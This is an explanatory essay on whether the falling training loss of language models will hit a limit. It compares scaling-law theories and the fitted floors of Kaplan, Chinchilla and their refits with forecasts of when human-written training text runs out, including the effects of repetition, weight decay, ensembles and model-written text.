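Showing that there is no way around an obstacle is the hardest part of predicting that a trend will stop. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that a forecaster has to rule out every possible design, including those nobody has imagined, rather than just show that one will fail. It adds that optimists can also fail to imagine obstacles. A forecaster can make some progress by finding a constraint that applies to a whole class of designs, as the thermal voltage does to ordinary transistors. The constraint only has to hold until the forecast date.

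A date depends on how far away the limit is and how fast people are approaching it. If a quantity doubles every *T* years and has to grow by a factor *F* to reach the limit, the time left is

*T* × log₂ *F*

Aircraft speeds doubled in about 20 years. At that pace, they would take about 19 years (20 × log₂(770/400)) to rise from 400 miles an hour in the mid-1940s to the speed of sound, 770 miles an hour. The formula assumes that the pace will not change, which does not follow from the physics of propellers.

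| Forecast | What does not scale | Where it stops the trend | Grounds for ruling out a way round | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage in fast chips | Thermal voltage | Supply of about 1 volt | Good for ordinary transistors without refrigeration | About 2004, perhaps by coincidence |
| Heat in mainframes, 1980 | Heat that cooling can remove | Below 20 kilowatts in tightly packed circuits | Poor, since other circuits used less power | "Soon" |
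| Propeller aircraft | Speed of sound | Near 770 miles an hour | Good for propellers, but not for aircraft | None |
| Distance across a chip | Speed of light | A few gigahertz | Poor, since signals can take several cycles | None |

The leakage forecast comes closest to meeting all four requirements, but it was about voltage. To forecast clock speed from it, someone also had to set a limit on power and account for the fact that designers had almost finished dividing instructions into shorter steps. Engineers had published each of these pieces by 2001, but the researcher found nobody who had combined them and named a year.

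## Theories of why training loss falls, and where they say it stops

Device physicists could calculate the thermal voltage, and from it a minimum supply voltage for fast chips, years before anyone reached that minimum. AI researchers have looked for a comparable quantity behind the fall in training loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared their fitted formulas to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas as a whole but not its molecules. They made a forecast from the formulas alone, though they admitted that it was hard to know when to trust the formulas without an underlying theory, which they hoped somebody would find.

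### Two curves that had to cross

Two formulas from Kaplan's team described how loss falls, and neither included a floor that loss could not go below. The first assumed that developers used training compute as well as possible, and it made loss proportional to compute to the power −0.050. The second covered models so large that only the amount of training text limited them, and it made loss proportional to the number of tokens to the power −0.095.

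The team also calculated that ten times the compute was best used to train a model about five times as large on only about twice as much text. The amount of text therefore grew as compute to the power 0.27, and the lowest loss achievable with that text fell as compute to the power −(0.095 × 0.27), or about −0.026. The loss predicted by the compute formula fell about twice as fast, so at some point it would be lower than the lowest loss achievable with the text.

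The figures in the table are calculated from the paper's constants. A petaflop-day is the number of calculations a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ per second.

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss from the compute formula | Lowest loss the text allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. They concluded that their laws had to break down at or before that point, but warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The paper's own constants support the warning, because it gives two slightly different formulas for the growth of training text. The curves cross at about 11,000 petaflop-days with one formula and about 106,000 with the other.

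They also conjectured that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of how unpredictable text is. In that case, loss would level off at or before 1.7.

The editors of the 2003 semiconductor roadmap overlooked a contradiction between their own figures. Kaplan's team noticed the one in theirs, but a contradiction does not show which figure is wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found a similar crossing between the compute and data curves for models of small images. They thought the compute formula, the data formula or the rule for dividing compute could be wrong, but did not know which. They suspected that training would become more efficient as models grew, until the compute curve bent to follow the data curve. They also found that changing the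 exponent in the rule for model size by 5% moved the crossing a long way.

The 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training text turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of text should each grow roughly with the square root of compute. They tested this with a budget of about 12 petaflop-days, for which the 2020 rule gave a model size of 4.7 billion parameters and theirs gave 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one, which was trained on more text, reached a lower loss.

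If text grows with the square root of compute, the lowest loss it allows falls with compute at an exponent of 0.095 × 0.5, or 0.0475. This is almost the same as the compute formula's exponent of 0.050, so the two curves would cross only at an amount of compute far beyond what any computer could supply. Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about 6,800 petaflop-days. The compute and data were close to those at the predicted crossing, but the model had a fourteenth of the predicted parameters. Developers have since used far more compute, and loss has kept falling.

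Later researchers traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving embedding parameters out of its parameter counts, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). These parameters turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. One of the laws failed, as forecast, but the failure revealed a mistake in how people trained models and nothing about the entropy of text.

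### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

Suppose that after a certain phrase the next token is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time, and nothing earlier in the text helps to tell which. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61

A model that gives each word 50% has an average loss of 0.69. Better training can remove the difference of 0.08, but no model can get below 0.61. Averaged over all text, this minimum is the entropy of the text, and the rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the sum as an exact identity:

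loss = entropy + divergence

A larger model or more training text can reduce only the divergence.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so researchers estimate this irreducible loss by extrapolating from models of increasing size. The method works best when the models' loss comes close to the irreducible loss. For images of 8 × 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss at 602 nats per image from the compute trend and 599 from the data trend. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Their models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of these estimates.

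Text models were much further from their lowest possible loss, and Kaplan's team saw no sign that theirs were approaching it. OpenAI still described that limit as unknown when it published its loss record in November 2026.

The floor for a given text can be no higher than the loss a model has already reached on it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one character of English) by extrapolating from publicly released models. The best model in the comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. On these figures, training could still lower that model's loss by 7%. But the paper also repeats its analysis with 0.638 itself as the floor, which would leave no room for improvement.

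Kaplan's 1.7 nats per token works out to 0.57 bits per character, close to the 2026 estimate. The agreement means little, because the floor depends on the text. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code, 0.48 on a collection of legal texts and 1.11 on a set of mathematics problems. The floor also depends on how much preceding text the model is given. The 2026 estimate applies to a context of 512 bytes, less than a page, and a longer context makes the next word easier to predict. The thermal voltage, by contrast, is the same for every transistor at a given temperature.

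### How a small change in the floor changes the forecast

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the scaling law *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*, whose last two terms are the losses from limited model size (*N*) and limited text (*D*). Theoretical results for simple two-layer networks suggested an *a* of 0.5, and the best possible *b* in theory was also 0.5, but the fitted values were much lower, at 0.34 and 0.28.

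Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the same formula. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They estimated *E* at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, compared with 1.69 in the original. The original team confirmed that a badly chosen setting had made its fitting program stop too early.

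The table applies both fits to a model of Chinchilla's size and amount of training text.

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss from limited model size | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Total removable loss | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The two predicted losses differ by less than 3%. The refit raises *E* by only 7%, but it lowers the estimate of the removable loss by 31%. The refit's standard error of 0.03 is about a fifth of that lower estimate.

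The two fits' predictions diverge as models grow. If a developer made both the model and its training text 7.4 times larger, which takes about 55 times the compute, the original formula would predict a loss of 1.82. The refit puts the floor at 1.82, a loss no model could reach. With 10,000 times the compute, the original formula predicts 1.75, well below that floor. A large enough run on the same text could show which is right, but the runs used for both estimates had losses of 2 or more.

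The floor also depends on which formula the researcher chooses. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to models trained on code. The Chinchilla formula gives a substantial floor, while a newer one called Farseer gives a floor near zero. The paper defends the lower figure by pointing out that in a finite collection of text, almost any long passage occurs only once, so the passage completely determines the next token. This is a good argument about text the model has already read, but it is weaker for new text, where a passage can continue in ways the collection does not contain.

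Such disagreements arise because the floor and the exponents can compensate for each other. Over the range researchers have measured, a curve that falls quickly toward a high floor looks much like one that falls slowly toward a low floor. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, finds that lowering the assumed floor lowers every fitted exponent. Language models show the same effect. Kaplan's team assumed no floor and found that loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.076, while the Chinchilla refit, with a floor of 1.82, gives an exponent of 0.35.

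Models might keep becoming more useful even after their loss reaches the floor. Henighan and colleagues took image models whose loss had begun to level off and trained them further to recognise objects. The error rate kept falling as model size increased, following a straight line on logarithmic axes. The researchers concluded that the last small improvements in loss contain much of the information about what a picture shows.

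### Data on a surface with few dimensions

A theory that predicted the exponents independently would remove much of this ambiguity. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that real data vary in far fewer ways than they could. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but most differences between such photographs come from a limited number of features, such as the angle of the head or the lighting. The possible photographs then lie on a surface, or manifold, whose dimension *d* is the number of independent ways they vary.

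A network with *N* parameters can divide this surface into about *N* patches, each with a width proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*). If it treats the answer as changing steadily across each patch, its error grows with the square of the width. The loss grows with the square of the error, and therefore with the fourth power of the width:

removable loss ∝ *N*^(−4/*d*)

With a dimension of 40, the exponent is 0.1, and halving the removable loss takes about 1,000 times as many parameters.

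Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the formula by training one network to imitate another on artificial tasks whose dimension they could set. They also tested image classifiers and language models. For text, the dimension the formula requires depends on the floor. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, while the refit's 0.35 implies 11 or 12. A good independent measurement of web text's dimension could help to choose between them, but the review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the existing estimates as covering some small datasets.

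In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) call this case resolution-limited, because a larger model resolves the surface more finely. They also describe a variance-limited case, in which a developer enlarges one resource while the other stays fixed. Loss then approaches a plateau set by the fixed resource, and the gap between the loss and the plateau halves each time the growing resource doubles. A developer who ran out of text would see loss level off even if the text's entropy were far below the plateau.

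Researchers often use the theory to infer the dimension of their data from the exponent they measure. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fits an exponent of 0.54 for the amount of data and infers that its molecules lie on a surface of at least 7.4 dimensions. This inference assumes the theory is correct, so it does not test the theory. The theory also gives no stopping point, because the patches can always get smaller. Loss keeps falling towards the floor, whose value the theory does not supply.

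### Hidden features and skills

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, do derive a stopping point. They imagine data that come from *M* hidden features, whose importance declines as a power law from the first feature to the last. Each additional training example lets the model learn about one more feature, and it needs one more parameter to represent it. While the model and the training set are both much smaller than *M*, loss follows the familiar power law. The formula that fits their simulations is

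removable loss ∝ (1/*N* + 1/*T*)^α − 1/*M*^α

where *N* is the number of parameters, *T* is the number of training examples and α is the exponent.

In this model, loss levels off only when one resource limits the other, although the abstract describes the result as a plateau. When both pass *M*, loss drops to zero because there is nothing left to learn. If the data contain noise, the removable loss instead falls in proportion to 1/*T*. That would slow progress if α were above 1 and speed it up if α were below 1. The exponents for language are all well below 1, so the model implies that loss would fall faster once the power law ended.

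The removable loss would also fall below the power law before the trend ended, which would give some warning. With an α of 0.3 and equal numbers of parameters and examples, it is 10% below the power law when both numbers are a thousandth of *M*, 20% below at a hundredth and 41% below at a tenth.

Turning this into a forecast requires knowing *M*. Maloney and colleagues chose 1,000 for their simulations and wrote that it would be very interesting to find the value for real text or images. As long as the power law holds, researchers can infer only that *M* is much larger than their models and training sets. The noise result also requires the noise in different examples to be unrelated, and Maloney and colleagues were not sure that this is true of text. Their models are linear and, unlike language models, do not learn their own features.

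In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) base their theory on skills instead of hidden features. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the *k*th skill has a frequency proportional to *k*^−(1+α), then after a model has learned the first *n* skills, the loss from the rest is proportional to *n*^−α. If each skill takes up a similar number of parameters, loss falls in proportion to model size to the power −α.

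A model needs more text to learn rarer skills, because it has to see each skill often enough. The text needed for the *n*th skill grows as *n*^(1+α), where α is the exponent for model size, so loss falls with the amount of text to the power α/(1+α). The Chinchilla refit has an exponent of 0.35 for model size, which implies 0.26 for text, but its fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern more widely, in that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually predicts too low an exponent for training steps. It proposes a variant in which finishing one skill starts the learning of the next. In this variant the two exponents are equal, which is closer to the refit.

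In the skill theory, the power law ends when there are no more skills to learn. Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted a language model's behaviour into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly matched the observed exponent. But their method covers only skills that show up in an existing model, and the total number depends on rare skills that perhaps no model has learned yet.

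### Exponents measured from text

The theory in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to explaining training loss the way device physics explains transistors, because its inputs are measured from real text and it has no free parameters. It covers models limited only by the amount of training text.

They begin with how far back a model can usefully look. Words that are close together are strongly related, and the relation weakens with distance. If two tokens are *n* places apart, the strength of the correlation is proportional to *n*^−β. A training set of *P* tokens gives a noisy estimate of this correlation, with noise proportional to 1/√*P*. The model can learn from tokens at distance *n* only if the correlation stands out from the noise, so its horizon grows as

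*n** ∝ *P*^(1/2β)

They then ask how much a longer horizon helps. The entropy of the next token, given the previous *n*, falls towards a limit called the entropy rate, and the gap is proportional to *n*^−γ. Combining the two relations gives

removable loss ∝ *P*^(−γ/2β)

For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the measured γ is 0.265 and the measured β is 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141. Doubling the horizon takes 3.7 times as much text and reduces the removable loss by 17%. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT models, the exponent is 0.185.

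The team then trained language models from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured slopes agreed with the predictions within the margins of error for all 8 points they used from WikiText and for up to 10 of the first 12 from TinyStories. Different model designs gave similar values of γ, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

These experiments do test the theory, but only over horizons of up to a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can take in more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, which the team expects to be false for simpler networks. They mention artificial languages in which a different kind of network learns faster than the theory allows, so a better design might also beat the predicted exponent on real text. The formula also gives only how fast loss approaches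 the entropy rate, not the entropy rate itself.

Other researchers obtain power laws from different assumptions. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, study a model that predicts each word from the previous one alone and has limited room to represent words. They derive its loss from the model's width, the vocabulary size and Zipf's law, the rule that a few words are very common and most are rare. Their curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. Cagnetta and colleagues note that Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), found power laws in models trained on random walks through networks, where the data contain no obvious power law.

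Liu, Liu and Gore's *Superposition yields robust neural scaling* (2025) attributes the power law to interference between features, which overlap when a model represents more of them than it has dimensions. The squared overlap between two random directions in *m* dimensions averages 1/*m*. If this interference caused most of the removable loss, doubling the model's width would halve that loss, whatever the statistics of the text. The interference would end once the model had a separate dimension for every feature.

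| Explanation | Predicted exponent | What would end the power law | Measured for real text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on a surface | 4/*d* for model size | Only the floor | *d* for some small datasets |
| Hidden features | α, from the data | Passing the hidden dimension *M* | No |
| Skills in order of frequency | α for model size, α/(1+α) for text | The last skill | Frequencies roughly, length of the list no |
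| Overlapping features | 1 for width | One dimension per feature | No |
| Correlations in text | γ/(2β) for text | Only the floor | γ and β yes, entropy rate no |

All these theories produce a power law, so observing one is weak evidence for any particular theory, just as the stall in clock speeds was not enough to tell whether leakage or the speed of light was the cause. The theories differ about what happens at the end of the trend, but none comes with a measured value for the quantity that determines where the end is, whereas physicists in the 1990s knew the corresponding quantity for Dennard scaling, the thermal voltage, to several decimal places.

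### Breaks that appear only in the data

Some researchers do without a mechanism and use a more flexible formula. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed "broken" neural scaling laws, which join several power laws with smooth bends. A simple version with one bend is

*L* = *b* × *x*^(−0.15) × (1 + (*x*/*x*₀)²)^0.05

Here *x* is the compute, *b* is a constant and *x*₀ is the compute at which the curve bends. Far below *x*₀, the last factor is almost exactly 1 and loss falls with an exponent of 0.15. Far above *x*₀, the exponent is 0.05.

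A curve with a bend at *x*₀ describes a slowdown well once it has happened, but gives little warning. At a tenth of *x*₀, the bend raises a loss of 2 by only 0.001. Kaplan and colleagues found that training the same model from different random starting points changes the loss by about 0.02, and the bend does not add that much until compute reaches nearly half of *x*₀. A forecaster with only earlier data could fit almost any later value of *x*₀, or no bend at all.

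Hoffmann and colleagues found a bend of this kind. They fitted a separate straight line to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs and got three different slopes, so forecasts from small models differed from forecasts from larger ones. They left explaining the bend to later work.

Cagnetta's theory shows how understanding a mechanism could help researchers better predict where a trend will change. In WikiText, the power law for the correlation between tokens changes slope at a distance of about 32 tokens, and the team used only the shorter distances. If the theory still holds at longer distances, loss should also change slope once the training set is large enough for the horizon to pass 32 tokens. If β doubled there while γ stayed the same, the exponent would halve from 0.14 to 0.07. Researchers can measure β by counting pairs of tokens, so they could predict the change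 in loss before training a model large enough to show it.

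## Running out of training text as a forecast limit

The supply of human-written text is easier to measure than the entropy of text or the number of skills a model could learn. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, have used it to forecast when training text will run out. In 2022 they expected developers to use up all high-quality text by about 2024, and in 2024 they moved the date to about 2028.

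### Estimating the stock and its use

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the amount of text in existence with the amount in the largest training sets. To estimate the stock of high-quality text, they started with countable sources. About 170 million scientific papers of 6,000 words each come to a trillion words. They estimated digital books at 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words and public computer code at the equivalent of 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. Sources like these made up 30% to 50% of good training sets, and most of the rest was filtered web text, so they scaled the total up to about 9 trillion words.

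"Will We Run Out of Data?" combined five methods to estimate how much text of any quality exists. One multiplied the number of internet users by the amount each writes, and another used the size of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The estimates ranged from 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words, with a median of 740 trillion.

One projection of demand for training text extended the past trend, in which training sets doubled in size about every 16 months. The other started from forecasts of compute and applied the Chinchilla rule that training text should grow with the square root of compute.

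| Forecast | Stock | Middle date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text | 9 trillion words | 2024 | 2023–2025 |
| 2022, text of any quality | 740 trillion words | 2032 or 2040, depending on the projection | 2028–2048 |
| 2024, usable public text | 300 trillion tokens | 2028 | 2026–2032 |

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised the forecast in a new version of *Will we run out of data?*, mainly because of two findings. Carefully filtered web pages trained better models than books and papers did, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Developers could also train on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together, these changes turn the original 10 trillion tokens or so into 100 to 250 trillion, close to the new estimate of 300 trillion, without anyone having to write more text.

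The new estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three, but an error that large would move the exhaustion date by only a year or two because demand grows so quickly. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that private messages and closed social media could triple the raw stock but would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, which implies that demand doubles about every 11 months. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the estimated stock. Demand would reach the full stock after 4.3 doublings, or about four years, in 2028. With a stock of 100 trillion tokens the date would be late 2026, and with 1,000 trillion it would be about 2030.

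Developers' choices can move the date by a similar amount. Chinchilla used about 20 tokens per parameter, but companies often train a smaller model on more text because small models are cheaper to run. In the 2024 forecast, the stock lasts until 2027 if developers use five times as much text per parameter as Chinchilla did, but only until 2025 if they use 100 times as much.

Companies with the strongest models rarely publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't easily tell how close the largest runs of 2026 have come to the limit. Even small models can use a great deal of text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that SmolLM2, with only 1.7 billion parameters, had 11 trillion tokens of training text. Its ratio of tokens to parameters is more than 300 times the Chinchilla ratio. The paper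 also describes text rewritten by language models as a standard ingredient of training sets. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) reports that developers increasingly repeat their data, and it still cites the 2024 paper on the supply of text.

### When compute grows and text does not

In the scaling law *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*, the last term depends only on *D*, the amount of training text. If *D* stops growing, the loss cannot fall below *E* + *B*/*D*^*b*, no matter how large the model becomes.

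Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the law to the Chinchilla team's results on a collection of web text:

*L* = 1.87 + 521/*N*^0.353 + 1488/*D*^0.353

Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens and trains a 50-billion-parameter model on them. The size term is 0.087, the text term is 0.086, and the loss is 2.044. The table shows what happens as compute grows, first with enough new text to enlarge both the model and the training set, then with no new text.

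| Compute | Model and text both grow | Only the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.044 | 2.044 |
| 10× | 1.986 | 1.995 |
| 100× | 1.947 | 1.974 |
| 10,000× | 1.904 | 1.960 |
| Unlimited | 1.870 | 1.956 |

The shortage of new text has little effect at first, raising the loss by only 0.009 at ten times the compute. But even an infinitely large model can remove only the part of the loss that depends on model size, which is half of the removable loss. With enough new text, the same reduction would take about 50 times the original compute. Villalobos and colleagues, who used the original Chinchilla constants, estimate about 100 times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that pretraining compute has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, enlarging the model alone could replace roughly three years of ordinary progress.

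The formula also suggests that running out of text at 300 trillion tokens would raise loss only slightly. The text term there is 0.01 with Muennighoff's constants and 0.03 with the original Chinchilla ones. Estimates of the irreducible loss for the Chinchilla data differ by 0.13, so a forecaster could easily mistake the effect of a text shortage for the entropy of text. However, both values of the text term come from extrapolating the formula to about 200 times as much text as Chinchilla used, and a small difference in loss can still affect what a model can do.

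### The value of repeated text

Developers who run out of new text can train on the old text again. Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each further pass over the text is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. If *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, the effective amount of data is approximately

*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

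The constant *R*\* determines how quickly repeated passes over the same text lose their value. "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" reports a value of 15.4, fitted to 182 training runs, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

Four passes over a trillion tokens involve three repeats, so

*D*′ = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) = 3.73 trillion tokens

This is 93% of what four trillion new tokens would be worth. In one of the team's experiments, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion.

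As the number of passes grows, the exponential term approaches zero and *D*′ approaches *U* × (1 + *R*\*), or 16.4 trillion tokens. In the earlier example, this would lower the floor from 1.956 to 1.902. But the team found that extra parameters also lose value when text is scarce, and faster than extra passes do. When both effects are included, unlimited parameters and passes lower the loss only to about 1.95, which a developer with enough new text could reach with roughly 100 times the original compute.

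The formula assumes that extra passes over the training text never make a model worse. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in some runs and left most of those runs out of the fit, reasoning that a developer could stop training earlier.

Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated text directly, by comparing each run on repeated text with runs of the same model on new text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. After that, the value fell much faster than Muennighoff's 2023 formula implies. Under that formula, repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones, on average, after about 26 passes. Chai and Xiong found that they fell to half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and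 after about ten for models trained on 300. In about a quarter of the runs on repeated text that they could check, the final loss was higher than after a single pass.

They also found that the harm from repetition was almost proportional to the number of extra passes multiplied by the number of parameters per unique token. Larger models therefore do best with fewer passes over the same text. With one billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A developer who has run out of text can spend extra compute on parameters or on passes, but more of either makes the other less useful. For half a billion tokens, Chai and Xiong predict that loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and that using more compute would raise it.

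### Training methods for scarce text

Chai and Xiong kept the same training recipe throughout, and part of the limit they found comes from that recipe. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They started with standard methods and 200 million tokens. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for the best number of passes over the text for its size.

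The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a common technique that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this stronger decay, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with a best result of 3.75 with standard methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports a similar effect. It extends the Chinchilla formula with a separate penalty for overfitting and finds that strong weight decay reduces this penalty by about 70%.

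Kim's team then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their outputs. Averaging three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One theory is that text contains several clues to the same answer and each model tends to learn only some of them. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size was 3.17, and standard methods would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match it. The largest group the team actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as standard methods would have with 3.75 times as much text.

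Running many models at once takes a lot of computation, but a developer can have the group generate text and then train one small model on a mixture of that text and the original training text. A 300-million-parameter model trained this way kept 83% of the benefit of a group of eight.

These experiments are tiny by current standards. Kim and colleagues repeated them with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found about the same saving, which suggests that it may continue at larger scales. If it does, any given stock of text would be as useful as one about five times larger. This gain is in addition to the gain from ordinary repetition, because the baseline already used repeated passes.

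Diffusion language models might also get more from each pass over the text. They learn to restore hidden words anywhere in a passage, whereas ordinary, or autoregressive, models always predict the next word. Each pass hides different words, so the same passage gives the model a new task. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses Muennighoff's formula to compare the two on repeated text, and reports that diffusion models do better when text is scarce.

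### Text written by models

Developers can also generate more training text with a language model, often by giving it a document and asking for a new version, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. This seems unlikely to help when the model was trained on the same documents, since rewriting a text can't add information about the world that was in neither the text nor the model.

Roberts and colleagues trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text, had it rewrite the same text, and then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model did better than the best model trained on the originals alone. At the largest size, training for more than three passes over the originals alone had increased the loss.

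The result is consistent with the argument about information, because a training run extracts only part of what a text contains. Rewrites, like extra passes, let a model extract more of it. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on a mix of real text and text generated by another model of the same size. Including real text matters, since other researchers have found that models can deteriorate when trained on the output of earlier models.

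In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues used rewrites by SmolLM2, with plenty of natural text available. They estimated that the best share of rewrites in the training set rose from under 10% for their smallest runs to 32% at 10²² calculations, about 1/60 of Chinchilla's training compute. A model trained with that share did better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 types of text, using a tenth of the training compute, but was slightly worse on average. This is weaker evidence about a shortage, because SmolLM2 had been trained on 11 trillion tokens and its rewrites could contain knowledge from text that the new model never saw. That is probably why the best share for mathematics and code was 100%, since SmolLM2's training text covered both subjects better than the new model's did.

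For general web text, the best share of rewrites levelled off at about 32%. Rewrites differ in style from human-written text, so a model trained on too many of them predicts ordinary text less well. Roberts and colleagues account for this in their scaling law by making the irreducible loss depend on the share of rewrites.

### Which text counts

The 2022 forecasts for high-quality text and for all text were at least eight years apart, so the date depends heavily on which text is good enough to use. Recent work suggests that more text becomes usable as compute increases. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that, with enough compute, large models do best with no filter at all and even benefit from text that developers would normally discard. *Introspective X Training* (2026) labels each document with its quality instead of removing the worst ones. Keeping the poorer text helped,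 and it helped more as compute increased. Muennighoff and colleagues stretched the supply by replacing up to half of the training text with computer code, without reducing performance on language tasks.

Better selection of text has already greatly reduced the compute that models need. An experiment in September 2026 compared seven model designs, one from each year between 2019 and 2025, and seven public text collections from the same years. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different collections, so the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest amount of compute tested, 10¹⁹ calculations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold. Replacing the 2019 model design with the 2025 one cut it 3.7-fold. Making both changes cut it about 15-fold, less than the 44-fold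 expected if the two gains were independent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

Most of the newer collections in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, so developers got much more out of an existing archive. A forecast that treats text as a fixed number of equally useful tokens leaves out this progress. However, under the Chinchilla rule, a 12-fold saving in compute corresponds to using only about 3.5 times less text, and developers achieved it partly by discarding most of the archive.

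Strict selection may also help less as models grow. The experiment's largest runs used about 1/59,000 of Chinchilla's compute. A small model can learn only a little, so it gains a lot from seeing only the best text. A large model can learn from poor text too, and if it trained only on the best text, it would have to repeat that text many times. The experiment also left out model improvements that help only at large scale. Its figures of 12.0 and 3.7 may therefore not hold for the largest runs.

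### Whether the forecast will hold

The exhaustion forecast clearly meets the first of the four requirements for forecasting a break in a trend. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows 3% a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, the amount of text needed under the Chinchilla rule doubles each year, so the supply does not keep up.

The forecast that training text will run out also gives a date with a probability attached, which the warnings about transistor leakage did not, so people can score it. The 2022 version gave a 90% chance that developers would exhaust high-quality text by the end of 2025. It was wrong by the same team's later estimate, because it defined high-quality text too narrowly. The 2024 version gave an 80% chance of exhaustion between 2026 and 2032, and that period has only just begun.

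The forecast is weaker on where the trend stops because the effective stock of text, unlike the thermal voltage, depends on the filter, the number of passes and the training method. The forecast also gives only the date when training sets become as large as the stock. Loss could keep falling for some time after that, as the trillion-token example shows.

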